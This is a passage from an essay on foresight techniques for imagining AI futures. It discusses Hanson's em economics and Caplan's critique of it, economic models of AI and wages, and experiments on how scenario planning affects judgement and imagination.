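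Defenders of deliberately implausible scenarios can reply, as Inayatullah does for causal layered analysis, that accuracy was never the aim. On Voros's account, a preposterous future is useful if it exposes an assumption, even if that future never happens. Imagining the mutual societies can do this without making anyone's forecast worse, provided that the group doesn't start to believe in them. Many exercises would fail by this standard because they stop once the group has invented, for example, a world without governments. The group also needs to write down the assumption that this world violates, in this case that only a territorial state can provide everyone with an income, and look for evidence about it.

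Some assumptions will survive the check. People may reject a future because it violates a law of physics or a sound economic principle, and noticing that they relied on one is no reason to drop it. For the mutual societies, the group could find out whether any insurer or pension fund has ever supported people across many countries without a state to enforce its contracts. If none has, the group should probably put the government back into the scenario.

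## Deriving an unfamiliar world from standard social science

Forecasters can use economic principles to derive strange futures as well as to rule them out. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes one new technology, applies standard results from economics and many other fields to it, and accepts the conclusions however unwelcome.

The technology is brain emulation. An "em" is a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a detailed scan of its cells. Hanson compares this to writing a program that imitates an old computer so that a new one can run its software, which works even if nobody understands the software. An em would argue, fall in love and seek status much as the original person did, but its owner could also copy it, pause it or run it a thousand times faster.

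In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson lists the simplifications that make such a world manageable to analyze. He describes the new era once it has settled down and skips the transition. He assumes that competition faces little regulation and that nobody can modify ems much. Where he doesn't know why people have a habit, such as swearing, he assumes it will continue.

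In a passage that his colleague Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says he tries to "focus first on expectations, rather than on hopes or fears" because it is hard to say which way to push the future without knowing where it would go if nobody pushed. He adds that people overestimate how hard they can push. He also thinks that once people see an outcome as a problem to solve, a taboo keeps them from discussing failure to solve it except to scare others into trying harder. Backcasters, who start from the future they want, could use a forecast like Hanson's to see how much they would have to change.

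### Why wages fall to the cost of running a copy

Hanson's best-known result is about wages. He first derived it for a contract lawyer in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994). To use invented figures, suppose that human contract lawyers earn $30 an hour and that the computer for an em lawyer costs $1 an hour to rent and run.

1. A new copy of an em lawyer earns $30 and costs $1, so there is $29 an hour to gain from making one. A copy with no savings could even borrow the money for its own hardware.
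2. More people make copies. The extra lawyers have to charge less to find clients, and the wage falls to, say, $15.
3. A copy still earns $14 more than it costs, so the copying continues.
4. Copying stops being worthwhile when the wage is close to $1. Human lawyers then have to compete at that price.

This doesn't require most ems to like being copied. If a few good lawyers agree, their copies can fill the whole profession.

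The full formula, which Hanson gave to Gizmodo, also includes the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two ems competing. If training costs $1 million and each copy works 10,000 hours, training adds one cent to the hourly wage when there are 10,000 copies and $10 when there are ten. A rare job would therefore pay much better than an equally difficult common one.

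Talent, however, would hardly affect pay. Gifted lawyers earn more today partly because there are few of them, but a gifted em is as easy to copy as any other. Hanson concludes that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

The same assumption can change the working day. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the example of an em surgeon who is saved as a file after one good night's sleep. The hospital starts a fresh copy of the file each morning and deletes it when it gets tired, so the surgeon never needs to sleep again. Few people would think of this just by trying to be imaginative, but it needs no technology beyond the original assumption.

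The $1 wage depends on free entry, on copies being close substitutes for the workers they replace, and on nobody limiting the copying. Changing one assumption at a time gives different results:

| Assumption that fails | Invented case | Price of an hour's work |
|---|---|---|
| Free entry | One company owns every em lawyer | $2 or $11, depending on demand |
| Close substitutes | Some clients insist on a human lawyer | $1 for ems, perhaps $30 or more for those humans |
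| No limit on copying | The state licenses only enough copies to keep the price at $12 | $12, of which the licence is worth $11 |

The figures in the first row come from the textbook formula for a monopolist's price:

price = cost × e / (e − 1)

Here *e* is the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is 2, the company charges $2. If *e* is 1.1, it charges $11, and the ems may receive none of the difference.

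Hanson had considered such failures by 1994. He expected voters to demand a ban on copying, but thought a ban would only delay copying until another country went ahead with it. He preferred a tax. At $4 an hour on each copy, the price of an hour's work would fall to $5 instead of $1, and the government could pay the proceeds to people who had lost their wages. The $1 wage therefore assumes that nobody intervenes, which may not hold for lawyers, because they already restrict entry to their profession.

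### The baseline image under competition

The baseline image has AI instead of ems, but the same reasoning applies if firms can copy the AI cheaply and compete with one another.

The human supervisors lose their jobs first. Checking AI's work is itself office work, and a firm that pays people $30 an hour to do it will lose customers to a firm that pays $1 an hour for an AI. Human supervision survives only if one of the assumptions fails, for instance because a court requires a human signature.

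Firms survive, though few people work for them. In Hanson's world, organisations grow larger. The government can still tax firms, but it may collect less than expected because new competitors drive down their profits. The money goes to the owners of things that nobody can copy quickly, such as land, energy and perhaps computers.

People would need the benefit more, and a richer economy could better afford it, but we can't tell from supply and demand whether voters would secure it. The national government survives mainly because nothing in the derivation removes it.

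A fictional version might read:

> In 2045 AI does nearly all office work for little more than the cost of running it. A law degree adds nothing to anyone's pay. People live on rent, shares or a benefit, and the government raises most of its money from data centres and land.

Deriving a future this way clearly changes its content, and each change has a reason that critics can challenge. If someone objects that people will still earn wages for supervising AI, the group can ask which assumptions that person expects to fail.

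### The dispute with Caplan

Caplan, a libertarian economist, welcomed the book as a new genre, "hard social science fiction", and published ten criticisms of it on Econlib. One is that Hanson writes very little about biological humans. They would own most of the em economy and become rich people of leisure almost overnight, which raises questions about how many children they would have and what would happen to status, politics and religion. Hanson answered that very little happens to humans during an era that lasts only a year or two for them. But someone rewriting the baseline image would still want to know how these people would live.

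Caplan also disputed Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month, which is more than a 4,000-fold increase in a year. Hanson had estimated from existing technology that a 3D printer could copy itself in one to five weeks, and he argued that growth had already accelerated enormously twice, with farming and then with industry. In a later exchange on Econlib (2016), Caplan replied that zoning, regulation and scarce resources would stop such growth, and gave it a one-in-a-million chance even if ems arrived. Hanson answered that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier accelerations. Caplan accused him of "mechanically" applying growth theory where it was never designed to apply.

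Hanson then proposed a way to judge the book in *My Questions For Bryan*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asked critics to imagine giving the same task to a large sample of tenured social scientists, and to consider how he would rank among them in accuracy and in number of forecasts. By "accuracy" he meant agreement with what simple, widely accepted theories imply given the premise. A forecast could score well on this test and still be wrong about the future, so the test measures neither a content effect nor an accuracy effect.

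Caplan replied on Econlib that he would put Hanson at the 99th percentile or higher for number of forecasts but at the 20th for accuracy. He wrote that standard theories were "not enough to even get started", because everything depends on which people get emulated and no standard theory covers that. He expected employers to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who don't complain, and to treat them as slaves. In that case, he thought, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong.

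Hanson replied that much of the book, including its claims about low wages, fast growth, the effect of traffic on city size, and the practice of training a few ems and using many copies of them, doesn't depend on personality. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan assessed 23 quotations and concluded that the book was "only 80% wrong". In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of the quotations as misreadings, quibbles or cases that Caplan couldn't judge. Caplan disputed 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those disputes came from the idea that ems would be robot-like, so without it Caplan would have disputed less than a third. The sample is tiny and both judges had a stake in the result, but it shows how much of their disagreement comes from a single premise.

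Hanson reviewed research on the economics of slavery that Caplan had pointed him to. In *The Future of Slavery*, he argues that pain and total control worked for simple jobs such as rowing galleys or picking cotton, but that jobs needing initiative or care usually came with some freedom and a share of the income, even for slaves. He adds that the first ems would be successful people who had volunteered for a scan that destroyed their brains, and that such people would be unlikely to volunteer for slavery. Caplan had already objected that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists worked under threat of execution and succeeded quickly.

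Caplan answered the review on his blog, Bet On It, with his reasons for expecting slavery. He argued that most people won't see ems as human, so the law won't protect them, and that people will decide which brains to copy and how the copies live. In his view, the main selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know what each worker can do. Copying removes that ignorance, because an owner can test a few dozen copies under threat of death, then punish any other copy that does worse.

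Both economists apply recognisable economics to the same technology, but one concludes that ems would be free workers and the other that they would be slaves, so the method can't settle how an em would live. An hour of em labour would cost an employer about $1 in either world, because a slave's owner also has to pay for the hardware. The dispute therefore matters a great deal for ems' marriages and politics, but much less for the wages of humans who compete with them.

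### Whether theory is another anchor on the present

Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, describes the book as a wager that much of social science is universal, so that commodity markets would work the same way in the Klingon Empire as in Babylon. Musgrave is glad somebody made the wager but thinks the book left out too much of politics. The book's longest discussion of war runs to about two and a half pages. Musgrave argues that it needed a theory of the state, because ems who care about status, property and clan loyalty would have plenty to fight over, and wars tend to produce central authorities.

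The political scientist Henry Farrell, reviewing the book in the Washington Monthly, doubts that social science can make specific predictions. He particularly objects to the assumption that competition quickly leads to efficient arrangements. He suspects that when firms come to resemble one another, politics and people's preference for their own kind explain it at least as well as efficiency does. He offers Hannu Rajaniemi's novels as an alternative extrapolation. In them, emulated minds are everywhere but live in vast hierarchies of exploitation rather than in markets.

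Alexander shares the worry about efficiency. Hanson's ems make decisions with prediction markets, which Hanson invented and has promoted for decades. Alexander compares this to a 1900 forecast that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. An author who assumes that the future will adopt the best institutions is likely to predict the ones he already favours.

Selecting theories can thus bring the author's preferences into the imagined future. The theories can also bring in assumptions from the present, because economists fitted them to societies of humans who have bodies, grow old and can't be copied. *Cosmic expansion vs uploads economics?* adds that uploads might surround the sun with solar collectors and gain so many resources that current economic assumptions no longer apply. Hanson also openly assumes continuity with the present in his rule that unexplained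 habits continue.

Hanson replies that nobody has data on the future, so theory drawn from past data is all there is. Critics who trust common sense over the theory also rely on the past, usually on a shorter stretch of it and without stating their assumptions. The past also covers a much wider range of conditions than the present. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan calls this theory a colossal failure for modern humans, but says that it finally applies once people can copy minds. Hanson regards the last few centuries of rising wages as the exception, so theory moved his forecast away from the present and toward the conditions of a much older world.

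This is a good defence of the wage result, which depends on little more than cheap copies and competing owners, but a weak defence of the swearing. Musgrave suggests how to separate the two kinds of result by asking which regularities would hold in any large society of agents and which come from the limitations of animals that evolved on Earth. Someone deriving a scenario could check whether each sentence would still be true if the workers had no bodies, childhoods or friends.

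### Language models came first

Hanson expected ems to arrive within about a century and before human-level AI, which he thought was too hard. *Welcome to the decade of Em* (Ozyrus, 2023) points out that Hanson didn't anticipate language models. He originally gave modest odds that the book would prove useful, but in a later post on Overcoming Bias he offered to bet on it and raised the odds to 80%, which now looks much too confident.

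The wage argument requires copying but not emulation, so it can also apply to language models. Developers can copy a model and spread the training cost over every copy, without having to find someone willing to have their brain scanned. Hanson had already derived a similar result for machines in general in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, where wages first rise as computers make people more productive, but can later fall as fast as computer prices once computers mainly replace people.

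The parts of the book about ems' childhoods, love affairs and retirement don't carry over to language models, because they assume minds copied from humans. The assumption that nobody can modify the workers much doesn't carry over either, since developers can retrain a model. Caplan expected ems to differ little from other AI because employers would pick docile people to copy. His objection is stronger for language models, because developers can train a model to follow instructions instead of looking for a docile person.

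### Derivations since 2025

Economists have recently applied the same approach to AI without ems. Much of this research is about what happens when AI makes *every* kind of work cheap. A lawyer earning $1 an hour would be poor if only lawyers were copied. But when all work becomes cheap, many prices also fall, and what a wage can buy depends on the things AI can't make more of.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, works this out with a standard production function:

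Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Output (Y) depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital such as factories and railways (K), and land (W). In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, or aA × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ. AI that can do any job adds to L. With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a wage that starts at $30 changes as follows, in today's purchasing power:

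| What grows a hundredfold | New hourly wage |
|---|---|
| Labour only | $4.75 |
| Labour and capital | $18.93 |
| Labour, capital and land | $30 |

Better technology could offset the fall in wages. In the second row, productivity would have to rise by about 58% to bring the wage back to $30. Barnett thinks technology may well offset the fall for many years, but expects technical progress to slow eventually while land and energy stay scarce. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045 at about one in three, and notes that people could still live well on dividends or welfare. The source of the benefit therefore matters more to the baseline image than the supervisors' pay.

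Restrepo is more optimistic about the average wage. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their current wages. A competitive economy already arranges work to maximise output, so the move can't raise the total. Their wages with AI must therefore be at least as high as their old ones. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for land or other scarce resources. Barnett assumes such competition, so the two forecasts differ largely because of their assumptions about scarcity.

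Restrepo's model separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may never be worth the computing power needed to automate it. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, though Restrepo only calls it an intriguing possibility. The three-day office week in the baseline image could survive if it consists of supplementary work that isn't worth automating, but the workers' wages would stay below the cost of replacing them with AI.

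Other economists change one assumption and keep the rest. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks need far more computing power than mental ones. If the gap is large enough, people keep doing essential physical work for a long time and labour keeps a share of national income. The supervisors in the baseline image would lose their jobs, while plumbers would prosper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides work by how easily anyone can measure the result. The price of measurable work falls to about the cost of the computing power it uses, while work that is hard to measure earns a premium until somebody finds a way to measure it. Supervisors might then earn well, but only as long as nobody can automate judging whether AI has done a good job. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace end up in jobs building AI.

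Because these derivations are explicit, readers can catch mistakes in them by checking the equations, which a forecast imagined in a workshop would not have. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) concludes that human wages fall to zero once AI fully replaces human labour. Its wage formula includes the factor L₁ raised to the power β₁ − 1, where L₁ is the amount of human labour. If β₁ is below one, as is usual in such models, the wage rises without limit as human labour disappears, because the formula treats human and AI labour as complements. Zero wages may still be a reasonable forecast, but they don't follow from that equation.

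Derivations of political institutions are rarer. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises two relevant talks from a July 2025 workshop. Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that technological competition can push states to reduce protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with an evolutionary game theory model in which citizens can keep their welfare under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. The benefit in the baseline image may therefore depend on how many rival powers there are in 2045, which the image's author did not consider. David Duvenaud, one of the workshop's organisers, later wished they had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, "even implausible ones".

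## Experiments on how foresight exercises change imagination and judgement

To find out whether a workshop technique works, researchers have to try it on people and compare the results. They have mostly done this for scenario planning, in which a group considers several scenarios and judges its plans against them. Apart from the 2026 futures-wheel studies, few of the experiments measure whether the futures people describe have become less like the present. They usually measure what people think of a forecast, a plan or a decision, as the premortem trials do, so the results are only indirect evidence about familiarity bias.

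By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using scenario planning. Yet in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments on how it affects managers' judgement, all with students. They also mention a field study that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but this may be because successful companies are more likely to use it.

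### Whether scenarios make people more confident

Two of the three student experiments measured confidence, and they reached opposite conclusions. Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to give a range for each of their forecasts. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, which meant they had become less sure. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students forecast things such as profit margins and market share. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, give the example of the number of medals won at a forthcoming Olympics. Schoemaker ran more than one experiment, so both descriptions may be right. There was no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges anyway after more time to think.

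Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates make five-decade forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group that used none.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may be due to the control group or to the MBA students' greater familiarity with their task. The two measures also differ. A scenario can give someone new reasons for a best guess and show them how far off that guess might be, so they could become more confident in the guess and still widen the range around it.

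Phadnis and colleagues then ran three experiments with practitioners, as part of a project on American freight transport. The participants were people whom transport agencies had invited for their knowledge, including company owners, executives and government planners. Each of them first judged a list of possible investments, such as highways, railway lines and ports, over a 30-year horizon. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of organisations in every group. The group spent the morning discussing its scenario, and each member divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed between one and three as wasteful. In the afternoon everyone heard what the other groups had decided. The table compares judgements from before the workshop with those at the end of the day:

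| Host and subject | Judgements compared | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department, 16 investments | 343 | Judgements rated "highly certain" | 46% | 46% |
| Ocean port, 15 investments | 285 | Average confidence | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| Federal transport agency, 13 kinds of infrastructure | 351 | Choices of the least flexible way to invest | 65% | 50% |

Average confidence hardly changed, but many individual judgements did. At the state department, 55% of judgements changed, either in the recommendation or in the expert's confidence, and at the port 69% did. The share of judgements in favour of investing also fell at the state department, from 80% to 73%.

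The morning session had a more systematic effect. When a group at the port had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the judgements that changed became more favourable, compared with 31% when the group had found the investment wasteful. This suggests that spending a few hours imagining one future can shift people's real recommendations towards investments that would be useful in it. The evidence is slightly circular, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful.

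At the port, experts who were certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, whereas 71% of all judgements changed. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because someone already certain that a port should expand cannot become more favourable to expansion. But if the gap is real, a single strange scenario is least likely to change the minds of the people surest that AI will always need human supervisors.

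None of the three experiments had a control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone. Some of the changes might therefore have come from a day of conversation with colleagues, or from answering the same questions twice. At the federal agency, the questionnaire also identified which options were more flexible, which may have hinted at the desired answer. The agency's 351 choices came from only 27 experts. If the correlation between choices by the same expert were 0.3 (an illustrative figure), all 351 would carry about as much information as 76 independent choices. The shift towards flexibility may well be real, but it is less certain than the reported significance level suggests.

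### Framing bias and familiarity bias

The third student experiment looked at framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are described. A minister might approve an AI system that lets 600 of 1,000 clerks keep their jobs, then reject it on hearing that 400 will lose theirs.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated that quality themselves. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, Meissner and Wulf randomly assigned the students to a full scenario process, part of one, or a control group. This makes the result more convincing than a before-and-after comparison, but Derbyshire and colleagues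 doubt that it carries over to executives facing real strategic problems.

Reducing framing bias would make the minister give the same answer to both descriptions, but both descriptions assume that there will still be clerks, jobs and a ministry to employ them. A person can judge such proposals consistently and still imagine a world far too much like today's. Someone who imagines a world without jobs might also change their mind about it when they hear it described differently. Scenario planning may reduce both biases, but a researcher would have to measure them separately.

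### How imagining a future can make it seem more likely

Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. People tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. Imagining that outcome had made it come to mind more easily, though they had learned nothing new about either candidate.

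Detail can have a similar effect. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would break off relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, though both were below 1%. This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, because two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone:

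P(invasion and break) ≤ P(break)

The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made a better story but a less probable one. Scenarios consist largely of such reasons.

Derbyshire and colleagues explain that Schoemaker proposed that scenario planning works through this fallacy because stories make neglected outcomes seem more likely, which leads people to widen their ranges, so one bias partly corrects another. They now doubt this, because neither the freight experiments nor a similar one of their own reproduced Schoemaker's result. But the freight experiments are a weak test of the idea, because the experts rated their confidence in recommendations, not the probability of any scenario, and read finished scenarios instead of writing their own.

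If imagining a scenario does make people think it more probable, a group could leave a workshop less attached to the present but too confident in one particular alternative. For example, the futures wheel scenario in which people have children early and inheritance tax decides elections had a probability of about 12%, based on made-up figures. A group that spent an afternoon filling in its details might come to think it quite likely.

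A facilitator could check for this by giving several groups different futures and asking each group how likely its future is. Suppose four groups work on the four versions of the baseline image, at most one of which can come true, and answer 40%, 35%, 30% and 45%. The answers add up to 150%, so at least some are too high.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. Those who read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches, then thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to picture vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought it less likely. A world without firms or wages may also be hard to picture, and participants who try and fail could end up more convinced that the present will continue. This is a reason to give people a detailed description of an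 unfamiliar world, as Dator does, before asking what they think of it.

### How briefing material steers a group

In the doctoral thesis *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, Crawford (2021) tested how much the information people receive influences their scenarios. The experiments used short descriptions of a university, a zoo or a confectionery company, written in high-threat and low-threat versions. Crawford concludes that even very small changes in information can bias how people generate ideas, connect causes and evaluate the results. Crawford lists the lack of control conditions as a limitation. Without a neutral description for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the threatening version made people more pessimistic or the mild one made them complacent.

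*There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* (Crawford, 2023), a conference paper at the University of Warwick that is still listed as unpublished, draws on nine studies with managers, executives and postgraduates over six years and on three continents. Crawford reports that real but one-sided information about the business environment can "dramatically alter" how people see the future. Their judgements of what is plausible appeared even more consistent because they shared a bias. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how large the changes were.

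If Crawford is right, a group may agree that a future is plausible mainly because everyone read the same briefing. This further weakens the case for Wagschal's rule of unanimity in futures wheels. It also complicates comparisons between techniques. If one group reads about robot rights before doing causal layered analysis and another reads about productivity before drawing a futures wheel, the reading could cause most of the difference between their scenarios.

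Facilitators could use this influence as well as guard against it. In *Psychological biases and heuristics in the context of foresight and scenario processes*, Schirrmeister, Göhring and Warnke (2020) consider whether each bias hinders or could help a scenario process, and recommend changes to the method accordingly. For instance, a briefing about several very different societies might make today's institutions seem less inevitable. RAND's workshop used history for a similar purpose.

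### The AI in Journalism Futures workshop

The Open Society Foundations, a network that funds civil society groups, ran one of the larger foresight exercises on AI in 2024. In it, 880 applicants from about 70 countries submitted short scenarios of how AI might change journalism and public information over the next five to 15 years (Caswell and Fang, 2024, *AI in Journalism Futures*). A panel chose 40 of the applicants, and the organisers invited 20 more guests. Many of the participants expanded their scenarios before meeting for two days in Italy.

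Almost all participants agreed that AI would fundamentally transform how people get information, and none argued that the existing media could continue much as they were. But relatively few scenarios described a transformation in any detail. Many scenarios, including some from the workshop discussions, were minor variations on the present. One participant said, "The vision is the past." These scenarios still included websites, fixed articles, mass audiences, and search engines that send readers to publishers.

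People can sincerely expect a transformation and still have no picture of it. Many of the people in Dator's workshops expected the present to continue, and they imagined futures to match. The journalists expected a transformation but described much the same kind of future. Persuading them that AI will be powerful would achieve little, because they already think so.

Caswell and Fang suggest that participants lacked the concepts and vocabulary to describe a very different system. They also came to regret having "journalism" in the project's name, because the word carried so many assumptions. Most participants worked in or near journalism. In about 20 conversations outside the workshop, technologists seemed better able to reimagine the news, though Caswell and Fang call this evidence anecdotal. This may be because technologists have less invested in newsrooms, not because they are more imaginative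 in general. They might find it just as hard to imagine a world without software companies.

Some ideas from the small groups also seem not to have reached the full meeting. Many participants reported afterwards that the presentations were less bold and creative than the small-group discussions. Some were relieved to learn that they weren't the only ones who expected extreme change. Klein designed the premortem for people who keep their doubts about a plan to themselves, and people may do the same with their strangest expectations. A researcher who examines only the presentations may therefore underestimate what people imagined. A facilitator could collect anonymous written drafts before anyone presents.

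The project was not an experiment, and these observations are the organisers' interpretation. One of its five final scenarios, "Machines in the Middle", has AI gathering and producing much of the news essentially without journalists, which is far from the status quo. But the organisers distilled the five scenarios from all the submissions and discussions, so the workshop may not have caused this departure. The project also collected scenarios from before the workshop and planned to publish them anonymously. Independent judges could compare these with what the same people wrote afterwards, which would at least show whether their images of the future had changed.

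### How often researchers test their exercises

Computing researchers increasingly use scenarios, but recent reviews of their work say little about whether the exercises have any effect. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. AI was the main subject of 21, all but one of them from 2022 or later. The reviewers sorted the papers by their main purpose:

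| Main purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learn what users and other affected people need and value | 22 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine technological futures | 12 |
| Encourage ethical reflection | 10 |
| Anticipate threats | 10 |
| Explore how people see new technologies | 5 |

None of these purposes is to test whether scenarios change what people can imagine. The review does examine how researchers "evaluated" scenarios, but the term refers to who judged or reflected on the content. Non-experts helped write or evaluate the scenarios in 64% of the papers, a figure that describes participation but doesn't show that anyone's thinking changed.

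In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) screened 2,621 of the most cited papers in a related field, human–computer interaction, which studies how people use computers. Only 205 (8%) discussed the future comprehensively, and another 259 mentioned it in passing. Few of the 205 looked far ahead. Some used speculative design, which explores "what if" questions through invented objects and stories, but even these often assumed that the future would follow in a straight line from current technology and behaviour.

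It can be hard to judge whether an imagined future is anchored in the present. Harrington and Dillahunt (2021) worked with young Black adults to design future technologies, and every future the participants imagined contained some form of racism. They found it hard to imagine technology in a world without it. This may be a limit on imagination, or it may be a reasonable forecast by people who know the problem well. Counting the features of the present in each future would not show which, because it would treat racism the same as any other feature, such as office buildings.

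Neither review's main findings include the number of exercises that researchers tested for an effect, so they don't show what share were tested. As a rough indication, Derbyshire and colleagues write that experiments are extremely rare in foresight, although an earlier count found 23 distinct ways of building scenarios.

### Whether a laboratory task can test a foresight process

Some people in the field think experiments are the wrong tool. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that organisations behave as they do because their surroundings are complex and changing, and that a laboratory removes this complexity and change. Others object that an experiment isolates one cause, whereas events in a complex system seldom have only one.

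Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the world is complex but defend experiments on parts of a process. They compare this to medicine, where researchers can test a drug and social support separately even if the two work best together. They want researchers to combine experiments with case studies, as Audia and colleagues (2000) did. That team used historical records to study companies that kept an old strategy after radical change in their industry. They then gave two groups the same task, telling one that the organisation had done well in the past and the other that it had done badly. The experiment confirmed that past success makes people less willing to change course.

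For scenario planning, Derbyshire and colleagues would most like to see experiments within companies running real scenario exercises, repeated across several companies. They admit this is difficult because colleagues in different groups talk to each other. Online platforms make it easy to assign people at random, but participants choose to take part and usually work alone, so they miss the group discussion that may matter most.

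They expect results to vary between settings, so they prefer conceptual replications, which test the same idea by different means and which, they argue, cannot strictly fail. Yet they also count unsuccessful attempts to reproduce Schoemaker's result as evidence against the conjunction fallacy as an explanation. The second position is better, because there would be little point in testing a technique if no result could count against it.

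Mintzberg's objection is persuasive for claims about organisations. Phadnis and colleagues note that Shell, the oil company best known for scenario planning, uses it continually. An hour-long experiment with students can't show what years of practice do to a company. But many foresight exercises are short. Visitors to Dator's furnished futures in Hawaii spent 45 minutes in each, and participants in a premortem write for only a few minutes. A two-hour experiment is a fair test of whether a workshop of the same length produces more varied scenarios.

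### Why civilisation-changing AI is hard to simulate

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose a different kind of experiment, in which researchers record how people behave when they use a simulation of a technology that doesn't exist yet. In one study they cite, participants worked for a humanoid robot boss. The robot blinked and moved its neck automatically, but experimenters watching through cameras controlled its decisions.

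Rahwan and colleagues identify three threats to such experiments:

- Participants may not behave as future users will, since people are poor at predicting even their own feelings in familiar situations.
- The experimenters may simulate the wrong technology. Surveys about 20 years ago asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but the field developed in another direction.
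- Society may change in the meantime, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

A more realistic simulation helps only with the first. To limit the other two, Rahwan and colleagues advise researchers to choose technologies that already exist, at least as a small prototype, and that have moderate effects and produce them quickly. Their example of what to avoid is the supersonic flying cars in a novel by Ada Palmer, which lead to the collapse of nation states. The collapse would take years or generations, and participants would have to imagine the new society as well as the cars.

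The most ambitious AI scenarios have the same problems, so Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or AI that decides which patients to treat first. This is sensible for predicting how people will behave, but each experiment changes one technology and leaves the rest of society as it is, much like the baseline image. Even many such experiments, each on a different application, would not show what happens when all the applications arrive together.

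A narrow experiment could still test one assumption in the baseline image, that firms will pay people to supervise AI in 2045. Researchers could hide known mistakes in an AI's office work and pay people to check it three days a week for several months. If these supervisors soon approved nearly everything, the assumption would be less plausible.

These difficulties matter much less for an experiment on imagination, because participants write about the future as people of today and don't have to stand in for the people of the future. Researchers could give groups the baseline image and two hours to rewrite it. A third of the groups would use a technique such as causal layered analysis, a third would discuss the image freely, and a third would only be told to make the world less like today's. Judges who didn't know which groups were which could then count how many of the baseline image's assumptions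 survived and rate how well each new world fitted together. The instruction-only groups are important because a technique may do no more than tell people to imagine something different.

Such an experiment would need more groups than most foresight studies have had. A standard approximation for comparing two conditions is:

groups per condition ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the difference between the conditions in standard deviations, and the formula gives the number of groups needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. A very large effect, with *d* equal to 1, requires about 16 groups per condition, or 240 people if there are three conditions and five people in each group. If *d* is 0.5, still a respectable effect, the experiment requires about 63 groups per condition, or 945 people, so several universities would probably have to run it together.

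## Whether these techniques make AI scenarios more accurate

Even a very large experiment on imagination could show only that a technique makes imagined futures less like the present, not that it makes them more like what happens. People in the field disagree about whether it is fair to expect accuracy from these techniques.

Avin, who surveyed the tools for exploring AI futures, concludes that none of them can reliably predict the future of AI. Avin still considers them useful because they widen the range of futures that people consider, so that fewer events come as a surprise, and give people a common language for discussing which futures to aim for. Avin also observes that specialists' predictions tend to be poor even when their research is good.

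Forecasters reply that a wider range of scenarios helps only if events fall inside it more often than they would by chance. A ministry that prepared for a hundred randomly drawn futures would also be surprised less often, but the preparation would take enormous resources. Nobody has time for more than a handful of scenarios, so choosing five implies that they deserve more attention than the rest.

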